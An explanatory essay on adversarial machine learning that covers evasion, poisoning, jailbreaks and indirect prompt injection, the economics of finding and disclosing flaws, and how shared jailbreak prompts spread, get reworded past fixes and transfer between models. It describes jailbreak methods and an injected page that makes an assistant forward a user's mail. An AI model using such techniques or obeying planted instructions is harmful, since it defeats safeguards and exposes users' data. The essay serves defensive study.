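# Finding weaknesses before attackers do: attack and defence in adversarial machine learning

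## What does it mean to attack a learning system, and to find its weaknesses first?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, face-recognition gates, chatbots and AI agents, which are language models that can browse the web, run code or send mail on a user's behalf. All of them can have ordinary software bugs, but the field concerns weaknesses that come from the learning. A learning system's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in examples rather than from written rules, and a person who understands those patterns can exploit them.

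In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's first serious work to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. They complain that many researchers think the field began in 2014, with the finding that barely visible changes to a picture can fool a neural network.

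### Data that react to the model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Its designer collects labelled examples, fits the classifier to most of them and checks its accuracy on the rest. This accuracy predicts accuracy in use only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the collected ones, an assumption known as stationarity. The assumption is reasonable for many tasks, such as reading handwritten addresses, since people don't change their handwriting when the post office buys a new machine to read envelopes.

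Spammers change their mail in response to filters. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), describes how simple statistical filters worked well at first, until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up telltale ones with punctuation. Fraudsters also adapt. In an example from a later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), they find out that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to many small ones. Ordinary drift, such as the slow change of vocabulary over the years, is an easier problem. Methods for coping with drift allow the data to change over time but, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, not as "a function of the classifier itself".

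They modelled the situation as a game with costs. Their filter treats each word as separate evidence. Word *x* adds log [P(*x* | spam) / P(*x* | legitimate)] to the message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each alteration the spammer makes has a cost, since a garbled advertisement sells less. A spammer who knows the filter looks for the cheapest set of alterations that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if their total cost *W* is smaller than the gain Δ*U* from getting the message through. Suppose a message is 3 points above the threshold, adding an innocent word takes off 1 point, misspelling a telltale word takes off 2, and each change costs 1. One change of each sort is enough, at a total cost of 2. The spammer will make both changes if getting the message through is worth 5, but not if it is worth only 1.5. A defence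 can therefore succeed by making evasion too expensive, even if evasion remains possible.

### Evasion, poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have caused a classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a driver would still have recognised the signs.

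In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. For example, a spammer can send junk mail full of words that are common in legitimate business letters. If the owner of a spam filter regularly retrains it on new spam, this mail enters the training data, correctly labelled as spam, and the filter starts to block legitimate letters too.

Language models brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but answer when the request is recast as a scene in a play. Developers train these models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Jailbreaks exploit cases where the training to follow instructions overrides the training to refuse, or use wording that the safety training didn't cover. A universal jailbreak is a single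 technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

Prompt injection can happen even when the user is honest. Someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and say it is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to an old flaw in databases, where text typed into a form could run as a command.

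Despite the many papers on these attacks, it is unclear how often they happen outside laboratories. At a 2022 seminar, Kathrin Grosse reported on interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139 (*Security of Machine Learning*, edited by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues). She and her co-workers had found real cases of evasion and poisoning, but neither was frequent at the time. Some services did see many attacks. The face-recognition company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the mathematical methods common in the literature.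 The success of these crude methods is weak evidence about what the same attackers would do against a better detector.

### The threat model, and what to assume the attacker knows

We can't judge whether a system is secure without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can do.

An attacker may want to get something harmful past the system, make the system useless for honest people (as with the poisoned spam filter), or extract private information from it. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which is the aim of a jailbreak.

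Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. White-box attackers have full access to its internals, while black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Between these extremes, an attacker who knows the task but not the model can collect similar data, train a substitute model and build the attack on that. Such an attack often works on the real target too, and this success against a different model is called transfer. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge, since someone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows at least that it works on pixels.

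The attacker's capability is which data they can change and by how much. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, can add code that never runs but cannot remove the code that does the damage.

Once these three are fixed, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. To evade an image classifier, the attacker starts from a picture *x* of true class *k* and looks for an altered picture *x′* that maximises

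max over *l* ≠ *k* of *f*ₗ(*x′*) − *f*ₖ(*x′*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*max,

where *f*ₖ is the model's score for the true class, *f*ₗ its score for a wrong one, and *d* measures how much the picture has changed. Once the first expression is above zero, the model gets the picture wrong. With white-box access to a neural network the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel so that this quantity rises fastest, and repeat.

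A defender has to decide how much to assume the attacker knows. Cryptographers long ago adopted Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In machine learning, the principle requires that a defence hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) warn in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic surprises. Analysts therefore often assume that the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the features, which are the properties of the input that the model uses.

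Lowd and Meek argue in *Adversarial Learning* that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. This is surely true of most spammers. But the same paper gives efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which are simple classifiers that add up weighted evidence, so an attacker's ignorance protects the defender only until the attacker makes the effort to learn how the classifier works. A white-box test, which assumes full knowledge, shows the worst case, but it may lead a designer to discard a defence that would have held for a useful time against the actual attackers.

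The comparison with ciphers is also limited by a lack of proofs. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. People use most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

### Weakness, technique, working attack, fix

When people say that someone has "broken" a system, they may mean that the person found a weakness, a technique or a working attack. A weakness is a property of the system that makes harm possible. A technique is a general way of exploiting a weakness, and a working attack is a specific input that currently succeeds against a specific system. A fix is a change that stops attacks, and it is more valuable if it removes the weakness than if it only blocks one attack.

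In prompt injection, the weakness is that the model receives data and instructions through a single channel. The technique is to plant instructions in material that the model will read, and a working attack is a specific web page that makes a particular assistant leak its user's mail. If the developer blocks the wording on that page, that attack stops working, but attackers can still use the technique. Training the model to disregard planted instructions counters the technique, though perhaps incompletely. Neither defence removes the single channel.

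### The reactive cycle: the story of image spam

Reactive security means fixing weaknesses after attacks occur. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) divides it into four steps. The attacker analyses the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and develops a countermeasure, usually by retraining the model on the new samples or adding new features, and the cycle repeats. For example, a spammer notices that the word "cheap" gets mail blocked and writes "che4p" instead. The designer retrains the filter, which then treats "che4p" as a spam word too.

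Image spam went through several rounds of the same cycle. In about 2005, filters classified messages by their text, so spammers moved the text into attached pictures, which the filters did not check. Spammers sent enormous numbers of these pictures in 2006 and 2007. Filter designers stopped individual attacks by taking digital fingerprints of known spam pictures and blocking anything that matched. To counter the technique itself, they also ran text-recognition software on suspect pictures and passed the recovered words to the old text filter.

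Spammers countered both defences by distorting each picture with random noise, so that no two copies had the same fingerprint and the software could no longer make out the letters, while people still could. The results looked much like CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to block spammers' bots. Designers then stopped trying to read the words and trained classifiers on visual features that separate spam pictures from the photographs and charts that people ordinarily attach.

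Image spam then declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks. Roli and colleagues call the cause of the decline debatable. The countermeasures may have deterred spammers, or pictures may have taken too much time to generate and too much bandwidth to send. In the terms of the 2004 game, the cost *W* had overtaken the gain Δ*U*, but the decline alone does not show what had raised the cost. The two explanations may overlap, because evading the classifiers could itself have made the pictures harder to send. According to the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues, the spammers' likely next move was to imitate legitimate pictures, which would have needed more colours and elements, and therefore larger files. The disappearance of an attack is therefore poor evidence that the defence worked.

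### The proactive cycle

Proactive security means looking for a system's weaknesses before attackers do. In Biggio and Roli's version, the designer models the adversary, simulates the attack, evaluates its impact, and develops a countermeasure if the impact is serious. The designer then repeats these steps on the improved system before release.

The designer of a text-based spam filter in 2004 might have started by writing a threat model: the spammer wants a person to read an advertisement, knows that the filter examines words, and can send anything that a mail program will display, including pictures. The designer would then turn a few thousand old spam messages into pictures, mix them into the test mail, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring at rising attack strength, because the classifier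 that is more accurate on clean data may fail sooner as attacks get stronger. If the damage justified the expense, the designer would add text recognition and repeat the process, and distorted pictures should come up in the second round. Developers of language models call this kind of exercise red teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or inviting others to attack it, to find its weaknesses.

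A simulated attack can also make a system look safer than it is. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive attempt worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they supposed that their classifier's complicated, nonlinear form protected it. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Biggio, Roli and co-workers, including Šrndić and Laskov, then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following their gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. An attack designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces is an adaptive attack. Static evaluation, which tests a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, has since made many defences for image classifiers and language models look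 stronger than they were.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, expect that simulating attacks in advance will force the attacker to spend more time, skill and resources on each step of the reactive cycle. The system should then stay useful for longer with less attention, but they do not promise that the cycle will stop. A designer can simulate only the attacks that somebody has thought of, and Biggio and Roli regard the unforeseen ones as the real threat in many security problems. They also grant that in some applications reacting may be more convenient and more effective than a purely proactive approach. A footnote in the chapter on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues adds that, in certain abstract models, a defender who only learns from past attacks can compete with one who plans ahead.

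## When is a defender better off for having found a weakness first?

Finding and repairing a weakness before attackers use it can prevent attacks, but the benefit is not certain. Attackers might never have found the weakness themselves. Announcing a repair reveals the weakness to them, and many users are slow to install repairs. The search also takes skilled people away from other work. Most of the evidence on whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks comes from ordinary software, where people have kept records of flaws and repairs for decades.

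### The calculation

Suppose a defender finds a weakness that nobody else knows about yet. Let *p* be the probability that attackers would have found it by themselves within some period, say five years, and *H* the harm they would then have done. Let *D* be the harm that attackers do after the announcement, to users who have not yet installed the repair, and *S* the cost of the search. The net gain from having looked is

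*V* = *pH* − *D* − *S*.

When *H* is 100, *D* is 30 and *S* is 5, a *p* of 25% gives *V* = 25 − 30 − 5 = −10, so the defender would have done better not to look. If *p* is 70%, *V* is +35. If faster repair cuts *D* from 30 to 5, *V* is +15 even when *p* is 25%.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla used a calculation like this to question the routine hunt for software flaws. He compared two possible histories of the same flaw. In the first, a friendly researcher finds it and the maker announces it together with a patch (an update that removes the flaw). Attackers then start to use the flaw against machines whose owners haven't installed the patch, causing a harm *C*pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it in secret for a while with a few associates, which adds a harm *C*priv. Eventually somebody notices, the maker issues a patch, and the public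 phase follows as before.

A person who has found a flaw can therefore disclose it and cause *C*pub for certain, or keep quiet and risk *C*priv + *C*pub with probability *p*. Disclosure lowers the expected harm only if

*p* (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

This is the condition *V* > 0 when the search costs nothing. Rearranged, it becomes *p* > 1 / (1 + *C*priv/*C*pub). If secret use does twice as much harm as public use, *p* must be above one third, and if the two are equally harmful, it must be above one half. Rescorla deliberately chooses assumptions that favour disclosure. For instance, he assumes that only attackers rediscover flaws, although a friendly researcher could also rediscover one and would merely disclose it later.

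### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The value of *p* depends on rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same weakness. Two studies from 2017 give rather different estimates of how often this happens.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of records on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a research group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and relied on zero-day flaws, which have no public patch. They checked which of the flaws outsiders had since found and made public. An owner who went through the stockpile once a year and threw out whatever had become public would lose 5.76% of it in the median year. The figure was 0.87% for a check every 90 days, and about 40% over the whole fourteen years.

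In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied bug records from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In the first version of the paper, they reported somewhat higher rates, reaching 19.6% for the whole data set in 2016. They revised it after finding that many duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

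If the yearly rate *r* stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵. The table gives this chance and the break-even point from Rescorla's inequality.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Chance within five years | Disclosure pays if *C*priv is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 26% | 2.9 × *C*pub |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 49% | 1.0 × *C*pub |
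| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 71% | 0.4 × *C*pub |

The answer can therefore depend on which study is used, and the five-year figures are less reliable than they look. In the Android data, people had rediscovered 13.9% of the flaws after one month, 20.2% after three months and 21.9% after a year. The figure levels off partly because the count effectively stops when a patch comes out, since nobody gains much by reporting a flaw that the maker has already fixed. If the flaws had stayed unpatched, people might have kept finding them. But some flaws may also be easy to find, so that several people find them at once, while the rest stay hidden. In the extreme case, where 22% of the flaws are easy and nobody ever rediscovers the others, the five-year figure would be 22% rather than 71%. We can't tell from the records which explanation is nearer the truth.

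RAND's low figure of 5.76% a year fits poorly with another of Ablon and Bogart's estimates. They used the 127 exploits with good enough dates to estimate how long an exploit lasts before an outsider finds the flaw behind it. The average was 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). If the risk is constant, as their model assumes, outsiders would find 1 − e^(−5/6.9), or 52%, of the flaws within five years, twice what we get by compounding 5.76%. The 5.76% is only a rough guide because it is the median of yearly losses that varied a lot, and it comes from a larger set of exploits that included some of unknown status. The constant-risk model implies that outsiders would find about 13% in the first year, close to the overall rate that Herr and colleagues found. They object that RAND's 5.76% is too low, but the two data sets may disagree less than the headline figures do.

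Neither study directly measures how often attackers find the flaws that defenders find. Herr and colleagues count any two parties who report the same flaw, including Google's own testing software, but criminals don't usually report the flaws they find. Ablon and Bogart compare one specialist group with the public. Discoveries may also not be independent, because researchers tend to examine products in which a colleague has announced several flaws, and many use the same tools. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak private keys, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other, which would be very unlikely if every flaw had the same small chance of discovery each year.

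The chance of rediscovery also depends on the kind of flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered its most severe flaws 16.9% of the time and those in the next tier 28.1%. A defender who found a flaw after months of original work should probably assume a low *p*, while one who found it in an afternoon with a popular tool should assume a high one.

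### Does removing one flaw from a large pool help?

The term *pH* is accurate only if an attacker who lacks this particular flaw does no harm, but an attacker needs just one flaw and may find another. If all flaws are equally easy to find, removing ten from a program with 1,000 makes the attacker search about 1% longer to find one, while removing ten from a program with 20 doubles the search time. Rescorla cites Anderson's argument that a large number of flaws, each unlikely to be found, favours the attacker, because finding one is much easier than finding them all.

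A large pool also lowers *p*. If people find flaws in random order, the chance that somebody rediscovers a given flaw can't exceed the share of all flaws found during the program's life. If the pool is practically unlimited, this share is close to zero, and disclosing a flaw causes *C*pub while preventing almost nothing. But a low rediscovery rate could also mean that flaws are very hard to find, as Ablon and Bogart point out. In that case there may be few of them, and removing each one would matter more.

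If hunting for flaws reduces the number left, people should find fewer of them in a program as it ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in ICAT, a public database of flaws. He followed four operating systems from their release, each with 39 to 111 recorded flaws, and could not confirm a decline in any. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, in a way he knew would exaggerate the effect, he got a half-life of about two and a half years.

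Even this half-life did not persuade Rescorla that disclosure is worthwhile. If attackers will eventually find every flaw, disclosure brings the harm forward, and economists give later harm less weight. With a discount rate of 3% a year, he calculates that disclosure is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery does at least 12% more harm than a friendly one. At a rate of 12%, it must do at least 52% more. He thought both unlikely, because secret exploits leak, by one estimate after about a month, and owners install patches so slowly that much of the harm comes after the announcement anyway.

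The point about leaks looks weaker now. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied stayed out of public view for years, though they came from a specialist group and may be unusual. Someone who can use a flaw quietly for six years can do far more than 12% extra damage. Rescorla described his data as in bad shape. He concluded that he could find no benefit large enough to justify the effort of looking for flaws, but he did not claim to have proved that looking is useless.

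Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with more careful data on a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long put security first. They traced each flaw through the history of the source code to the version in which it first appeared, then followed the flaws already present in the version of May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. They fitted a model to the report dates and estimated that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end of the study, and that the expected gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

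This is good evidence that a pool of flaws can shrink, but it shrinks slowly. Half of the old flaws that eventually came to light had survived for more than 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were looking, or how hard, so some hunters may have lost interest in old code. OpenBSD was also a favourable case because its developers were careful. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even these developers had made no progress, less careful ones presumably hadn't either. But OpenBSD did improve, and that is weaker evidence about everyone else.

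Later work extends the result. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. They found that both became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so developers keep adding new flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses rediscovery in Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox to measure how hard a flaw is to find, and concludes that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. Together, these studies are evidence against Rescorla's suspicion that the pool of flaws never shrinks, but they don't show that each search is worth its cost.

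### Which case does machine learning resemble?

The answer depends on what we count as one weakness. An attacker with gradient access to an undefended image classifier can usually turn an ordinary picture into an adversarial example, and small variations on it often work too, so the number of working inputs is practically endless. The same is true of jailbreak wordings. A developer who blocks these inputs one at a time is in the situation Rescorla feared. Even if attackers found nothing new for a year, they could keep using variations of what they have.

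But a repair may stop many inputs at once. The calculation needs another factor, *c*, for the share of the harm that the repair actually prevents:

*V* = *pcH* − *D* − *S*.

Here *p* is the chance that attackers find the technique, not the chance that they find one particular input. Suppose *p* is 70%, *H* is 100, and *D* and *S* are 5 each. A repair that blocks a single wording might prevent perhaps 1% of the harm (*c* = 0.01), which gives *V* = 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. A repair that prevents half of the harm (*c* = 0.5) gives *V* = 35 − 10 = +25. Against image spam, fingerprints had a low *c* and text recognition had a higher one. But *c* can fall after a repair is in place, as it did for both when spammers added random noise.

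Attackers are more likely to rediscover a technique than an exact input. Two people trying to get a chatbot to misbehave will hardly ever type the same paragraph, but both may well think of asking for a story. Defenders therefore have reason to search for techniques, and to judge a search by how many techniques it finds rather than how many prompts succeed. Rescorla's conclusion is consistent with this, since he limits his argument mainly to routine reports of new flaws of a known kind and says that research into new classes of flaw, or into defences, may well be worthwhile.

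He makes another exception that fits many AI systems. If the maker can repair a flaw without disclosing it, *C*pub may be much smaller. He doubted that this was possible for ordinary software, because attackers were rumoured to take patches apart to see what they fixed. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for all users at once without handing out a patch. Attackers can still notice that the chatbot has started to refuse something, but they have less to go on and no unpatched copies left to attack. Developers lose these advantages if they publish a model's weights, because people who have downloaded the model can keep the old version. Running the model on their own servers also doesn't help if they know of no good repair, and for AI models finding one may take far longer than installing it.

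AI models also differ from OpenBSD in how long they last. At least 61% of the lines of code in OpenBSD at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study were unchanged from the start, so the benefit of removing old flaws lasted for years. A developer who trains a new model replaces the whole set of learned patterns. Some weaknesses will carry over, as transfer between models suggests, and the developer can reuse the old tests to look for them, but other weaknesses will be new. A defender who expects to replace a model in six months should therefore use a much shorter period than five years when estimating *p*, except for weaknesses that the next model is likely to share.

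### The case for waiting

A defender with a limited budget also has to decide whether to protect everything that looks vulnerable in advance or hold some money back until attacks show where it is needed. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) argue that waiting can work nearly as well as protecting everything in advance, provided the defender learns from the whole record of attacks and does not overreact to the latest one.

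In their model an attack consists of a series of steps, and the defender spreads a budget *B* over the *N* possible steps. The more money there is on a step, the more it costs the attacker to take it. After each attack, the defender shifts some of the budget towards the steps that the attacker used. The attacker may know this rule, and need not behave rationally. Barth and colleagues compare the attacker's average profit with what it would have been against the best fixed allocation, chosen with knowledge of all the attacks to come. The difference is the defender's regret, and it shrinks as attacks accumulate. The main term of their upper limit on it, after *T* attacks, is

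*B* √(ln *N* / 2*T*).

With 100 possible steps, this is about 21% of the budget after 50 attacks and about 5% after 1,000. So a defender who starts with no knowledge of the attackers eventually does almost as well as one who predicted them correctly but could never change the plan.

The result depends on the defender seeing the attacks and learning which steps they used. A spam filter's operator usually does, because users complain, but the victims of a zero-day exploit may not notice the attack for years. The defender must also be able to move money quickly between defences, which is easier when it is spent on staff time than on a system that takes a year to rebuild. The comparison is also only with a fixed plan, and a proactive defender who keeps searching and revising could do better than any such plan.

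In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2009) reach the related conclusion that a defender who is unsure which point is weakest can rationally leave known gaps open, even when good defences are available. Their attacker repeatedly targets the weakest point, and each attack reveals that point to the defender. Suppose there are ten possible weak points, each costs 1 to protect, and only two are weak enough to be worth attacking. Protecting all ten in advance costs 10. A defender who waits suffers two attacks, each with a loss *L*, and then pays 2 to protect those two points. Waiting is cheaper if 2*L* + 2 is less than 10, which means *L* is less than 4.

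A defender who already knew the two weak points would protect them at a cost of 2 and suffer no attack. Finding out which they are is therefore worth up to 2*L*, and red teaming is one way to buy this information. Böhme and Moore also stress the cost of adding protection late. Waiting looks good if the defender can add it afterwards at the original price, but protecting more in advance makes sense if adding it later means replacing earlier work.

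Both arguments weaken when a single breach is catastrophic. If *L* is 1,000 in the example with ten weak points, waiting leads to a total loss of 2,002, compared with 10 for protecting everything, and the defender's ignorance hardly matters. The regret result guarantees a good average over a long series of attacks, which does not help a defender who cannot recover from the first. After one attack, with 100 possible steps, the formula gives about 152% of the budget, so it guarantees nothing.

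Rescorla's inequality supports the same conclusion. If secret use of a weakness would do 100 times as much harm as use after disclosure, disclosure is worthwhile once *p* is above about 1%. The operator of a spam filter can reasonably wait for spammers to reveal its weaknesses. A developer who fears that a jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon can't wait for attackers, and should search even for weaknesses they will probably never find. But if the public could cause the catastrophe too, *C*pub grows along with *C*priv, and the inequality doesn't justify announcing the weakness before repairing it.

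### What a head start is worth

Searching first is more attractive to a defender who has a better tool than the attackers. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws. This kind of advantage lasts until attackers have something comparable. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Attackers can run a downloaded model without its developer's supervision, so this gap is a reasonable first guess at the length of the head start. The head start could be shorter if attackers misuse a closed model.

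This is very little time by the standards of human bug hunting. In Ozment and Schechter's study, people found only five of OpenBSD's old flaws in the first six months and 16 in the first year, out of more than 80 that were eventually found. A model that searches much faster could find far more before attackers catch up.

The rediscovery rates from 2017 are then a poor guide to *p*, because they describe people who searched mostly in different places and with different skills. If defenders and attackers run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about the automatic testing tools of their day, which attackers were more likely to have if the tools were widely available. For a flaw that a model finds easily, *p* may be close to one as soon as attackers can get a model as good. The calculation then strongly favours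 defenders using their head start to look for flaws.

Repairing flaws is harder than finding them. Suppose a model reports 1,000 real flaws in the first month, and the software's maintainers can check and repair 50 a month. After six and a half months they will have repaired 325, and 675 will still be open. A faster model would lengthen the list without protecting anyone sooner. Users then have to install the repairs, and Rescorla noted that many machines remain vulnerable months after a patch comes out. Attackers need less time. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and the people who developed those exploits didn't have today's models.

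## How do attackers reuse techniques that others have published?

Developing an exploit can take weeks, but copying a finished one may take only minutes. In the game between spammer and filter, an attack is worthwhile only if its cost *W* is smaller than the gain Δ*U*, and publication can bring *W* close to zero. Suppose an attack costs 500 to develop, and each of 1,000 possible attackers would gain 20 from it. None of them would develop it alone, but once somebody publishes it and copying costs 1, all of them have a reason to use it.

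### Copying a prompt

Copying is well documented for ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawn from Reddit, Discord (a chat platform with many invitation-only groups), prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreak prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared these in two places over 42 days. For the eleven larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached websites that collect prompts 23 days later on average. One family took 109 days, apparently because its users on Discord asked each other not to post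 the prompts publicly, where OpenAI might notice them.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. So a few people seem to have done most of the development, while many others passed the results around. The data don't show how many people used the prompts without posting.

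The copied prompts worked well at first. Shen and colleagues put 390 forbidden questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which answered 41% of them without a jailbreak. With 55 prompts from the eleven larger families, it answered 68.5% on average, and with the best prompt it answered 99.8%. The 41% is high because the questions covered topics such as political lobbying, which the model rarely refused. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 52%.

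### Adapting it after a fix

The average success rate of these prompts fell from 67.1% on the June version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the version that OpenAI released in November 2023. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a blocked prompt, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

They then reworded the prompts automatically and tried again. Their best rewording method brought the average back up to 38.8%, and it usually needed fewer than ten attempts to outperform the blocked original. The most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

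If we assume that harm is proportional to the success rate, we can use these figures to estimate *c*, the share of harm that a repair prevents. For the average prompt, the November update prevented about 85% of the harm before rewording and 42% after it. For the most effective prompt, it prevented 52% before rewording and 14% after it. The figures for the most effective prompt matter more, because an attacker who can choose will use the prompt that works best. Three prompts from the smaller families succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording, perhaps because OpenAI had concentrated on the well-known ones.

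In 2023, the people adapting prompts were mostly patient hobbyists. AI agents can now do this too, and the Claudini experiments showed that they design far better attacks when given a library of earlier ones.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker can also develop an attack on a model they control and then use it on one they don't. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) made this approach well known. The method adds a string of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads, to the end of a harmful request. The gradient indicates which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to comply. A program tries many of these, keeps the best and repeats.

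Outsiders can't compute the gradient on a company's private model because that requires white-box access. But the finished suffix is text that anyone can paste into another chatbot. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) still cites this work as the most prominent demonstration that text jailbreaks transfer.

Attacks transfer between models because models with similar training data learn similar features. Suppose two image classifiers learn from photographs in which wolves usually stand in snow. Both may treat snow as evidence of a wolf, and a picture of a husky in snow will then fool both. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may learn to group requests in similar ways.

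Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this explanation on 20 models with downloadable weights, which make 380 ordered pairs. To measure how similar two models were, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal vector that each model computed for each prompt. For every prompt they then listed the 100 others whose vectors lay nearest. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the resulting sets of links between prompts, the similarity of the models is

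*m* = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|.

If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models, *m* is 50/150, or one third. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't depend on how the models handle refusals.

Angell and colleagues combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. Another language model scored how helpful and harmful the answers were. For each pair of models, a jailbreak's strength was its average score on the first model, and it counted as a success on the second if its best answer there scored at least 0.5. Strength on the first model predicted success on the second better when the models were more similar. Some dissimilar pairs also gave good predictions, but no very similar pair gave poor ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion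 parameters. These results concern how predictable transfer is rather than how often it happens.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. For three pairs of models, they trained one to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, a procedure called distillation. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, strong jailbreaks against the imitator became more effective against the model it imitated. This supports the idea that similarity increases transfer, though they tested only three pairs, and transfer did not closely track similarity during training. They suggest this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer of each network.

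The experiment is a problem for developers because an attacker can build a better practice target by collecting harmless answers, and a filter that looks for harmful requests would not block this. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison still wondered whether Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had ever dealt with the kind of attack described in the 2023 paper, and he too pointed to the company's classifiers.

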